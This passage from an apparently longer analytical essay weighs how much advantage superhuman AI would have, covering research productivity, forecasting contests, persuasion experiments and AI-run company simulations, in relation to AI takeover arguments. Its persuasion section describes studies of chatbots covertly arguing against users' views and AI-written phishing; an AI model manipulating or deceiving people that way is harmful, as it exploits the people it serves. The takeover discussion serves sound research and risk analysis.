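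This reply to the argument from culture changes what the original argument shows. On this account, AIs would be powerful because they are numerous and share knowledge, which would work even if no mind could think much better than the best human. The reply is therefore a reason to expect powerful AI, but not evidence that higher intelligence brings large returns.

### Do the easy discoveries come first?

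In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. People catch the easy fish first, and each later catch takes longer. Drug development fits this pattern. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one.

The best-known measurements come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. Their method rests on one equation:

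growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

They take the growth rate from data such as crop yields. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers, so that higher salaries don't count as more research. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If ideas were no harder to find than before, a constant number of researchers would produce a constant growth rate.

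Their best example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. This is growth of about 35 percent a year, and it stayed roughly steady from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period, the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its starting level. The 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues gives similar figures for other fields:

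| Field | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn seed, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean seed, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Whole US economy since the 1930s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

The size of the fall in research productivity depends on what counts as relevant research, but every version shows a fall. For chips, it ranges from 8-fold to 352-fold. The highest figure counts only Intel and AMD, and Intel was tiny in 1971. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund that found the same pattern outside the United States.

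The result depends partly on how one counts progress. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls it odd to treat exponential growth as normal. Between 1971 and 2014, doubling every two years made chips about three million times denser with only 18 times the research effort, so each researcher was adding far more transistors per chip than before. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

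Thorstad uses this evidence against the *singularity hypothesis*, the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad objects that growth like this rarely lasts. For example, a well-known model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

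Falling research productivity doesn't settle whether self-improvement would speed up, because better technology could also increase research effort. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and each doubling took about 14 percent more researchers than the one before. If machines did the research, and doubling chip density doubled the amount they could do, each doubling would add 100 percent more effort when only about 14 percent more was needed, so progress would accelerate. In the whole economy, though, productivity growing at 2 percent a year takes about 35 years to double. At the rate Bloom and colleagues measured, research productivity falls about sixfold in that time, so doubling research effort would be far too little to sustain that growth.

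The chip calculation assumes that denser chips translate directly into more useful research, and that factories and experiments can keep up. It shows that an explosion is compatible with an 18-fold fall in productivity, though it doesn't predict one. Thorstad's evidence is a good reason to doubt confident forecasts of sudden takeoff. It is weaker evidence about the value of higher intelligence, because Bloom and colleagues measured the return on adding more human researchers, and nobody has comparable data on adding more intelligent ones.

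### Evidence from mathematics

Mathematics offers something closer to such a record. The AI proofs that Aaronson reported in the autumn of 2026, such as that of the Unique Games Conjecture, answered questions that specialists had worked on for decades. A shortage of data had not held the specialists back, since they had all the definitions and needed no measurements. Culture contributed to the AI's success, because the AI could draw on the specialists' published work, but the specialists could draw on it too. The results also count against the fishing analogy, at least in mathematics, since problems that are nearly out of reach for human researchers may be much easier for a different kind of mind.

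It is less clear whether such an advantage comes from better thinking or from more of it. If 10,000 agents work on a problem for 100 hours, they put in a million hours, or 500 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. If each agent-hour were worth an hour of a good mathematician's time, 50 mathematicians could match that effort in ten years. The agents' advantage would then be mostly in speed and coordination, which would still be a real advantage and one that Kasparov's 50,000 opponents lacked.

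Mathematics may not be representative of other fields, because its researchers need no experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicted that AI would speed up mathematics and computer science more than particle physics or drug development. If a new drug takes three years of thinking and seven years of waiting for results from cells, animals and patients, an AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need seven years to develop it. The AI could save more time only by choosing better experiments, so that fewer were needed.

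Few military or political problems have a test of success as clear and quick as a computer's check of a proof. A famous proof may also bring little practical power, because researchers often work out a conjecture's consequences long before anyone proves it.

### One point on the curve

Human achievement shows that the world is not too complex for a limited mind to master much of it. A sceptic who says the remaining problems are different has to explain why problems should become unmanageable just above the human level, when that level was not a goal of evolution.

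Bostrom goes further in *Superintelligence* (2014), suggesting that humans are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation, because they were the first to do it. That would put humans near the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation, but it doesn't show how far above the human level more intelligence would still be useful.

To estimate how much more a better mind would gain, we would need to compare equal numbers of minds that differed in ability but had the same knowledge and tools. Humans and chimpanzees differ in all of these. If most of the gap between them comes from culture, an AI slightly more intelligent than people might gain only slightly more from the same knowledge. If intelligence multiplies the value of all that knowledge, the AI might gain a great deal more. What humans have achieved with 20-watt brains is consistent with both possibilities.

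The comparison with chimpanzees is especially misleading about conflict. Chimpanzees can't read human plans, repair a captured rifle or teach one another how a trap works. People who obtained an AI's inventions could, with enough time, study them and copy some.

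## How much room is there above human thinking, and do forecasting and persuasion show it?

A comparison with chimpanzees can't separate intelligence from culture, but psychologists have also measured the limits of individual human minds. Machines lack several of these limits. How much that helps depends on the task, and in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to help very little in forecasting and persuasion. Researchers have since tested AI against skilled people at both.

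### Limits that psychologists have measured

*Working memory* is the information that a person can keep in mind and use at once. In a typical experiment, a screen shows some coloured squares for a tenth of a second, goes blank for about a second, and then shows them again, sometimes with one colour changed. People nearly always notice the change with up to three squares, and do steadily worse from about four upwards. The psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed many experiments that kept people from rehearsing or grouping the items, and concluded in 2001 that the limit is about four items. Experts get around this limit by learning larger units, so a chess master can remember a familiar arrangement of six pieces as one item.

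Another psychologist, Gary Klein, studied how firefighters and other experienced people imagine future events unfolding. According to Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Klein found that these mental simulations usually contain about three causal factors and six steps. One professor predicted Poland's move to a market economy fairly well by following only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. Unemployment rose more slowly than the professor expected, probably because the government was reluctant to close unproductive factories, a factor the simulation had left out. Klein's numbers are a pattern across cases, not a measured maximum. Klein suspected that limited working memory keeps the simulations this small.

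Human reactions are also slow. Pressing a button when a light comes on takes about a fifth of a second, and choosing among several buttons takes longer.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated how much information passes through a person's deliberate actions. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, and the typist produces about ten bits a second. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded memorises one of 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible positions, or 65 bits, in about 5.5 seconds, which is about 12 bits a second. Other skills gave similar rates, although the eyes take in something like a billion bits a second. The estimate leaves out what the brain does without deliberate choice, such as recognising a face or keeping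 the body upright, so it doesn't measure the brain's total computing power.

Computers escape most of these limits. Sotala points out that ordinary computer models can follow thousands of variables at once, and trading programs react in less than a thousandth of a second. A language model that writes 100 tokens a second, at about four characters each, produces 400 bits a second by Zheng and Meister's measure, 40 times as much as the typist. The advantage in memory is less clear. A language model can have a whole book in its context, but Sotala warns that human working memory isn't like the memory chips in a computer. It may depend on telling relevant information from irrelevant information, which more storage alone would not improve.

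### What experience can teach

Extra speed and memory help only if a task has regularities to learn. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for showing how badly expert intuition can go wrong, described when it can be trusted. The expert needs to work in a *valid domain*, where observable cues have stable links to later outcomes, and needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. They considered medicine and firefighting fairly valid, but saw almost no validity in predicting individual stock prices or long-term political events. Even in a valid domain, outcomes can depend heavily on luck, as they do in poker and war.

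Whether a profession develops real skill depends largely on feedback. In a 1992 review that Sotala cites, the psychologist James Shanteau listed weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges among those who perform well, and stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts among those who perform badly. Weather forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and learn the next day whether they were right, while intelligence analysts face a new kind of case each time and may never find out.

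Kahneman and Klein concluded that long-term political forecasting is impossible, partly because of a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers. The experts' failure doesn't prove that, because simple statistical models did better than the experts in the same study. Kahneman and Klein's stronger argument is that Hitler, Stalin and Mao each began as a fertilised egg that could as easily have been female, and nobody could have predicted how the twentieth century would have gone in that case.

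Sotala's main objection is that a domain's validity, meaning how well its cues predict outcomes, depends on what the observer knows and can learn. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a theory of which cues mattered. By 2015, a program could describe people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends could. No friend could have learned what thousands of those cues meant. Real limits on prediction therefore don't imply that humans are near those limits, and a machine may find useful cues in a domain that seems unpredictable to people.

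A machine needs feedback too, though. It can study every past US presidential election in an afternoon, but there have been only 60, and being more intelligent doesn't give it more elections to learn from.

### A prediction that AI would not pull ahead

Narayanan and Kapoor put much less weight on speed and memory. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that people lose to machines at chess because they think slowly, but they say that few real tasks depend on rapid calculation. For most other tasks, they see the obstacles as missing knowledge and *irreducible error*, the error that remains because events are partly random. Narayanan said in a podcast from the digital-rights group EFF that doctors are held back by how little medical research has discovered, not by how slowly they compute. If people are already close to the irreducible error on a task, machines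 have little room to do better.

They predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They leave open how much to allow for minor human failings, such as limited patience or a tendency to give 90 percent odds to things that happen only 80 percent of the time.

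The blogger Scott Alexander replied that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded the best possible forecasting score, so there is no reason to think people have reached it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people forecast elections well because of training, data and tools, and that they never thought biology had set the level. They argue that forecasting needs fairly little computation, so a trained team with simple tools can already use nearly all the information in the evidence. They add that better polls would lower the irreducible error, and that advances in AI can improve human forecasting too.

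The clarification makes the prediction more reasonable but harder to test. A team with an AI forecaster can always match the forecaster by copying its answers, so a tie would not show that the people had contributed anything. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess, a person working with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. If forecasting is different, people with AI help should beat AI alone, or at least match it by using their own judgment.

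### Forecasting, from superforecasters to a draw

The best human benchmark comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead. From 2011, it entered thousands of volunteers in a tournament for the US intelligence agencies. They estimated the probability of events such as Robert Mugabe ceasing to be president of Zimbabwe by a certain date. The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

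On this scale, the volunteers whom the project named *superforecasters* scored about 0.125 in the first year, and the other volunteers about 0.185. The superforecasters' scores improved to about 0.035 in the second year, though on different questions. Scores usually get worse after people are chosen by their results, because some of those chosen were lucky. The superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the other volunteers were about events 100 days away.

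Sotala takes this as evidence that modest improvements in thinking can produce large gains in performance. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so they can't have considered far more factors than everyone else. But forecasting three times as far ahead may take only a small gain in accuracy. If a forecaster's Brier score worsens by 0.01 between 100 and 300 days, anyone who scores slightly more than 0.01 better will seem to see three times as far.

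AI reached this level quickly. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, and the best language model scored 0.101 (lower is better). This is the difference between being 91 percent sure and 89 percent sure, for someone who is equally sure of every answer and right as often as claimed. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two.

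By July 2026, AI systems had almost closed the gap with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that two equally good forecasters would show a gap at least this large 41 percent of the time by chance. It also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which more often concern unusual events.

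The comparison is indirect, however, because the superforecasters last took part in 2024 and the newer AI systems answered entirely different questions. The institute adjusts statistically for the questions' difficulty, but it says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch calls for a contest in which both groups answer the same questions, starting at the same time. Hatch works for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, as AI forecasting companies do.

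Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) adds that the superforecasters in the 2024 round worked largely alone. This could matter a lot because AI trailed superforecasters by only 0.02 points in October 2025, and teams in the original project beat comparably trained individuals by 0.025 to 0.05 in the first year and 0.01 to 0.04 in the second. However, the benchmark uses the median of many superforecasters' answers, which captures part of the benefit of a team.

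Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs the fairer test. Its professional forecasters, called Pros, answer the same live questions as a team of the ten best AI programs, or bots. The results are in points, based on the logarithm of the probability each side gave to the actual outcome. On yes-or-no questions, you can roughly convert the points into how much more probability the Pros gave to that outcome than the bots did.

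| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Extra probability the Pros gave to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 12% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 19% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The newest results, in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), give a p-value of 0.935 for the Pros' lead, which makes the contest a statistical draw. Individually, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, but bots took four of the top ten places, up from one the season before. Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that Pros also use language models in their work. As far as anyone can tell, then, skilled people with AI help did no better than AI alone.

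Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since nobody has shown AI clearly beating the best human teams. The prediction is less secure for trained individuals. Bots lost to them by a wide margin when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the essay, but had caught up about a year later.

### What a draw says about the ceiling

Equal scores could mean that humans and machines have both nearly reached the ceiling, or only that machines are passing the human level as they improve. We can't tell which from the scores alone. A Brier score of 0.081 is the best possible if the available evidence never justifies being more than 91 percent sure. If a better reader of the same evidence could be 97 percent sure, the best possible score would be about 0.03, and superforecasters would be far from it. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that forecasters can only be compared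 with each other, because any score depends on how hard the questions are.

Disagreement between equally good forecasters does give a clue. If one says a and the other says b, then

squared error of their average = average of their squared errors − (a − b)²/4

Averaging the two forecasts is therefore better than relying on either, unless they are identical. If people and machines have equal scores but typically differ by 20 percentage points, their average scores 0.01 better, which is about an eighth of the superforecasters' score of 0.081. If they differ by 10 points, the gain is only 0.0025. Neither can be at the ceiling while they disagree, but small disagreements leave little room for this kind of improvement, and a team of people and AI can achieve it by averaging their forecasts.

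AI and human forecasters disagree more on some questions than on others. Alexander asked two AI forecasters whether Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. They gave 7 and 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10. Before the US Federal Reserve's decision in September 2025, Good Judgment's superforecasters put the chance of an interest rate cut at 100 percent, while the estimate from an AI system that the *Financial Times* tested dipped below 90 percent. The Fed did cut rates, but one correct forecast can't show whether 100 percent was justified.

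Market prices are the best evidence for a low ceiling. ForecastBench gives AI systems the current price on each market question, which amounts to a forecast by everyone who has bet. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked 527 entrants in August and found that none had clearly beaten the price, after allowing for the number of entrants. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The price may contain nearly all the information there is, but some systems may also simply repeat it. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw.

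Some forecasters say they beat the markets. The founder of an AI forecasting company told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million on the betting exchange Kalshi in seven months. Results like that would mean forecasts can be much more accurate than market prices, but people rarely tell reporters about systems that lost money.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, doubts that AI forecasters are near their ceiling. Some of their faults look easy to fix, such as being unable to open certain web pages. He had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best people, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) he thinks that judgment matters less in forecasting than it seemed to. People often use judgment because proper research would take too long. An AI can do a week's research in half an hour, and one system read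 election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. Alexander's forecast about colds took five minutes, used 212 sources and cost $8. This speed counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed is irrelevant to most tasks, though the advantage it gives AI could be large in cost but small in accuracy.

If AI scores level off near those of the best people over the next few seasons, the ceiling is probably close. The bot team gained 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026 and only one more by the summer, which might be the start of a plateau. But each season's result is uncertain by several points, so it's too early to say.

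Matching people on standard questions also doesn't show how well AI can plan, because a planner in a conflict needs to know what the other side will do *if* the planner takes a certain action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at such conditional questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters. People and AI systems can also misjudge the same question. In the summer of 2026, both gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, within the year, but it solved one in September.

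### Persuasion, where people were not near the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion covers only cases in which people act against their own interests. They complain that people have little to lose in most tests. In one, an AI tried to persuade people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do willingly.

AI has clearly passed skilled humans at persuasion in a more ordinary sense. Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The champions and canvassers had trained for years at a task with quick and clear feedback, so they should have been close to the best humans can do, but they were still well below the limit of what is possible.

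An earlier study by Hackenburg and others, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), suggests why. Across nearly 77,000 people and 19 language models, the most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims, and changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A machine that can immediately recall or invent a relevant claim on any subject has an advantage over someone who thinks at 10 bits a second.

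Neither study shows that AI can get people to harm themselves, and the donation test has the same weakness as the £20 bonus. Researchers can't ethically run the most direct test. Phishing experiments, which test whether fraudulent emails can trick people into clicking a link, come closer, although phishing relies more on deception than argument. In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and others, 54 percent of people clicked on links in emails that an AI had researched and written by itself, the same share as for emails by human experts. For ordinary junk emails, the share was 12 percent. The sample was only about 100 people, and today's models are much stronger. Skilled swindlers do get people to act against their own interests, so this kind of persuasion is possible, but nobody has measured how far beyond human skill it can go.

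Circumstances can matter more than the persuader's skill. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied 3,160 people. For some, a chatbot covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. People asking for help with something else probably pay little attention to a stray political argument, and a chatbot, however intelligent, cannot make the subject come up more often without revealing that it is trying to persuade.

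This result is reassuring about secret manipulation, though a one-point effect across a whole electorate would be enough to swing a close vote. The 21 points are less reassuring, because they came from a single conversation whose purpose was not hidden. But many people have no firm opinion on economic policy, and changing a survey answer has no consequences for them.

Argument can also weaken firmer beliefs, but only partly. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Narayanan told EFF that no "magic piece of text" will ever persuade people of something they never wanted to believe, and nothing in these experiments contradicts that.

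*Superhuman* persuasion means doing better than the best people, while *unlimited* persuasion would mean getting anyone to do anything. The evidence supports only the first. Suppose that a good canvasser persuades 4 people in 100, that an AI persuades 12, and that each person decides independently. If a plan needs any one of ten people to agree, the canvasser succeeds 34 percent of the time and the AI 72 percent. If it needs five particular people to agree, the canvasser succeeds about once in ten million attempts and the AI about once in 40,000. The AI is more than 200 times better but still almost always fails. An organisation can therefore protect itself against a superhuman persuader by requiring several people to approve a dangerous action separately, provided that the AI can't choose whom to ask or keep trying until they all say yes.

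## Does extra intelligence stop helping in long-range strategy?

In their 2022 essay, Barak and Edelman argue that superior intelligence helps least in long-range strategy, and that an AI would have to excel at it to take over the world. The head of a company or a country may wait ten years to learn whether a strategy was right, while a forecaster gets a score when the question closes and a canvasser knows within minutes whether somebody will donate.

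They sort work by its *planning horizon*, which is how long a plan must run before anyone can judge its success. Designing a bridge is short-term work in this sense, although the bridge may stand for a century, because engineers can test its stability before they build it. A plan to maximise a company's value over the next decade is long-term work. From this distinction they argue as follows:

1. The further ahead a plan reaches, the more uncertain its results become.
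2. Beyond some horizon, elaborate analysis predicts no better than simple rules, just as detailed weather models eventually do no better than historical averages.
3. Extra intelligence therefore brings a large advantage in short-term work and a small one in long-range strategy.
4. AI will be worth much more as an engineer than as a chief executive.
5. People can use short-term AI themselves, without giving any AI long-term goals.
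6. An AI with long-term goals would therefore face humans equipped with short-term AI, and would have no decisive advantage over them.

To illustrate step 3, suppose a simple rule captures 60 percent of what is predictable about an outcome, and an elaborate analysis captures 90 percent. If 80 percent of the outcome is predictable a month ahead, the analysis explains 24 percentage points more of the outcome than the rule. If only 2 percent is predictable ten years ahead, the difference is 0.6 points.

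Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that a machine might far outperform people in many fields and make plans spanning years. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. If an AI adviser suggested selling a product at a loss to gain market share, the human could check the reasoning. The all-AI firm would do much better only if its chief executive found strategies too complicated to explain, like a chess program's queen sacrifice that depends on thousands of possible replies. They see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games.

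AI Impacts accepts only part of this argument. It says a plan's difficulty depends on how chaotic or complex its surroundings are, as well as on how far ahead it looks. Good simple rules may also be hard to find, so a chaotic field can still demand great skill. As the horizon lengthens, each further increase in intelligence helps less. AI Impacts concludes that the gap between a superintelligence and well-equipped humans may be smaller than people expect, but that the argument doesn't show that it is close to zero.

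The division by profession is also rough. A commenter on the essay pointed out that scientists plan over decades too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

### Swedish doctors and Swedish bosses

Barak and Edelman's main evidence about people comes from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues. Nearly all Swedish men of the relevant generations took the army's enlistment tests at about 18. Dal Bó and colleagues linked the results to official records of the men's later jobs, incomes and political careers. The cognitive tests covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial thinking and technical understanding. The army combined the results into a score from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.

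| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Standard deviations above the average man |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |

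Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent in that ability, about three standard deviations above average. But about one man in five scores as high as the average head of a large firm. Those firms paid their heads three times what doctors earned, so they could presumably have hired cleverer people if that had been worthwhile.

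In the same table, the average score of heads of firms rises with the size of the firm, which points the other way, since a larger firm has more people to coordinate and probably longer plans. The heads of the largest firms score almost the same as lawyers and judges. Doctors do score higher, but Swedish medical schools choose students largely by their grades, so the doctors' average partly reflects how hard it is to get in. Dal Bó and colleagues studied who enters politics and found that politicians were abler on average than the people they represented, but they did not measure how much more a cleverer mayor achieves.

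Boards also choose leaders for many qualities besides intelligence. If they picked one man in 1,000 on intelligence alone, those chosen would average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. If they picked on the sum of four unrelated, equally weighted qualities, including intelligence, the average for intelligence would be only 1.7. An average of 0.85 would require about 16 such qualities, which could include luck and connections. On these assumptions, the Swedish figures suggest that intelligence has rather little influence on who gets the top job, which partly supports Barak and Edelman.

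*Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018), a later study of the same enlistment tests by Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer, is consistent with this. It found that the typical head of a large Swedish company was in the top 5 percent of men on a combination of cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height. AI Impacts suggests that a trade-off between intelligence and something like charisma could explain the Swedish scores. AI systems are already persuasive, so a machine might not face that trade-off.

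### Why the cleverest leader may not stand out

Even if intelligence matters a great deal, we should expect only a weak link between intelligence and success among leaders, an effect statisticians call *range restriction*. People who have worked with executives often notice that the cleverest one isn't the most successful, but this doesn't show that intelligence stops helping at the top.

Suppose that intelligence and performance have a correlation of 0.7 in the whole population, and that firms promote only people of similar, high ability, so that the spread of intelligence among leaders is 30 percent of normal. The correlation among leaders is then

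r = (0.7 × 0.3) / √(1 − 0.7² + 0.7² × 0.3²) = 0.21 / 0.74 ≈ 0.28

Differences in intelligence account for 49 percent of the variation in performance in the population (the square of the 0.7 correlation), but only 8 percent among leaders. Each additional point of intelligence still helps as much as before. The share is lower because leaders differ less in intelligence, while luck, health and other factors vary as much as ever. For the same reason, height may explain little about who scores most in a professional basketball league, where almost everybody is tall.

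This correction leaves the Swedish averages unchanged, because they aren't correlations. It also assumes that the benefit of extra intelligence stays constant, and data on humans can't show whether that holds far above the human range. Range restriction is a reason to give little weight to a weak correlation among leaders, but it isn't evidence that a superintelligent leader would be much better.

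Barak and Edelman treat test scores as a rough human equivalent of what they consider AI's main advantage, processing a lot of information quickly. The equivalence is doubtful, because a large enough set of AI copies could read every email, contract and complaint in a company of 10,000 people, which even an executive who scores three standard deviations above average can't do.

### From 27 hours to a working year

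Barak and Edelman expected AI to have a "sweet spot" at fairly short horizons. The best-known measure of how long a task AI can manage comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's *task time horizon* is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

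According to METR (2026), this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It has since grown faster, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

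A person works about 2,000 hours a year, and going from 27 hours to 2,000 takes 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 22 months and bring public models to a year of work in the autumn of 2028. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, it would take until the middle of 2030.

The growth rate of METR's time horizon is better established than its length. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would move the date by about four months.

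Some increases in the time horizon are much harder to achieve than others of the same proportion, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. AI passed the 2-to-30-minute range some time ago, so the finding is more a reason for caution about the older part of the trend than about the recent part.

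The larger problem is that a long task and a long planning horizon are different things. A big computer program may take 2,000 hours to write, but tests can show within minutes whether it works. A decision to enter a new market may take an afternoon, but nobody can judge it for five years. METR measures how long tasks take, while Barak and Edelman's argument is about how far ahead one has to plan, so an AI could finish a year's programming unaided and still be a mediocre strategist.

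Skill at short tasks might not carry over to long-range strategy, partly because of how AI companies train their models. They use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Barak and Edelman warned that the useful signal may shrink exponentially as the reward moves further away. If each step has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, 37 percent of attempts survive 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 survives 1,000. A model can practise programming millions of times with automatic checks along the way, but it can't complete a single real-world practice run of a ten-year strategy.

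METR's own tests of judgment support this concern. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when models were asked to design new tests of AI, they produced nothing that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

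Ordinary office work is another check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the projections are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Critics have told Naam that some of the real tasks may be impossible, which could matter a lot. If 15 percent of requests fail for reasons such as missing information, a model has to succeed at 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. Even so, a gap this large suggests that the 27 hours apply to tidy, well-specified tasks and that messy work is considerably harder.

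### AI in charge of a company

Several research groups have put AI in charge of simulated firms, where a strategy that takes more than a year to show results can be tested in days of computing. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave each of 16 models a fictional software company with no customers and $1 million in cash. The models ran their companies for 500 simulated days, setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers. The models could not see how satisfied customers were or what they would pay, and competitors kept raising customers' expectations.

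Only three models finished any run with more money than they started with. Claude Fable 5's best run ended with $12.6 million and GPT-5.6 Sol's with $11.3 million, but Fable went bankrupt in one of its three runs and Sol in two. A simple program that kept prices fixed, targeted a few customer groups and adjusted capacity to recent use made $15.8 million, more than any model.

Simple rules did as well as elaborate analysis here, as in step 2 of Barak and Edelman's argument, but probably not for the reason they give, which is that nothing much better exists. Chen and colleagues loosely estimate that a perfect manager could make $2.2 billion, about 140 times what the program made. The program also had an unfair advantage, because its designers tried many settings in the simulator and kept the best, while the models had no practice runs.

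The length of the simulation doesn't seem to be the main difficulty either. When Chen and colleagues cut it to 50 days, every model they tested still lost money, although such a short run leaves little time for an investment to pay off. Removing the competitor made the task much easier for the only model they tested that way.

Newer models have since beaten a simple program in a different simulation. In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) had eight AI-run firms compete in one market for 500 days, each starting with $500,000. They then repeated the contest, replacing each model in turn with a rule-following program.

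| Chief executive | Average gain or loss | Runs ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$117,000 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,000 | 0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,000 | 0% |
| Simple program | −$47,000 | 0% |
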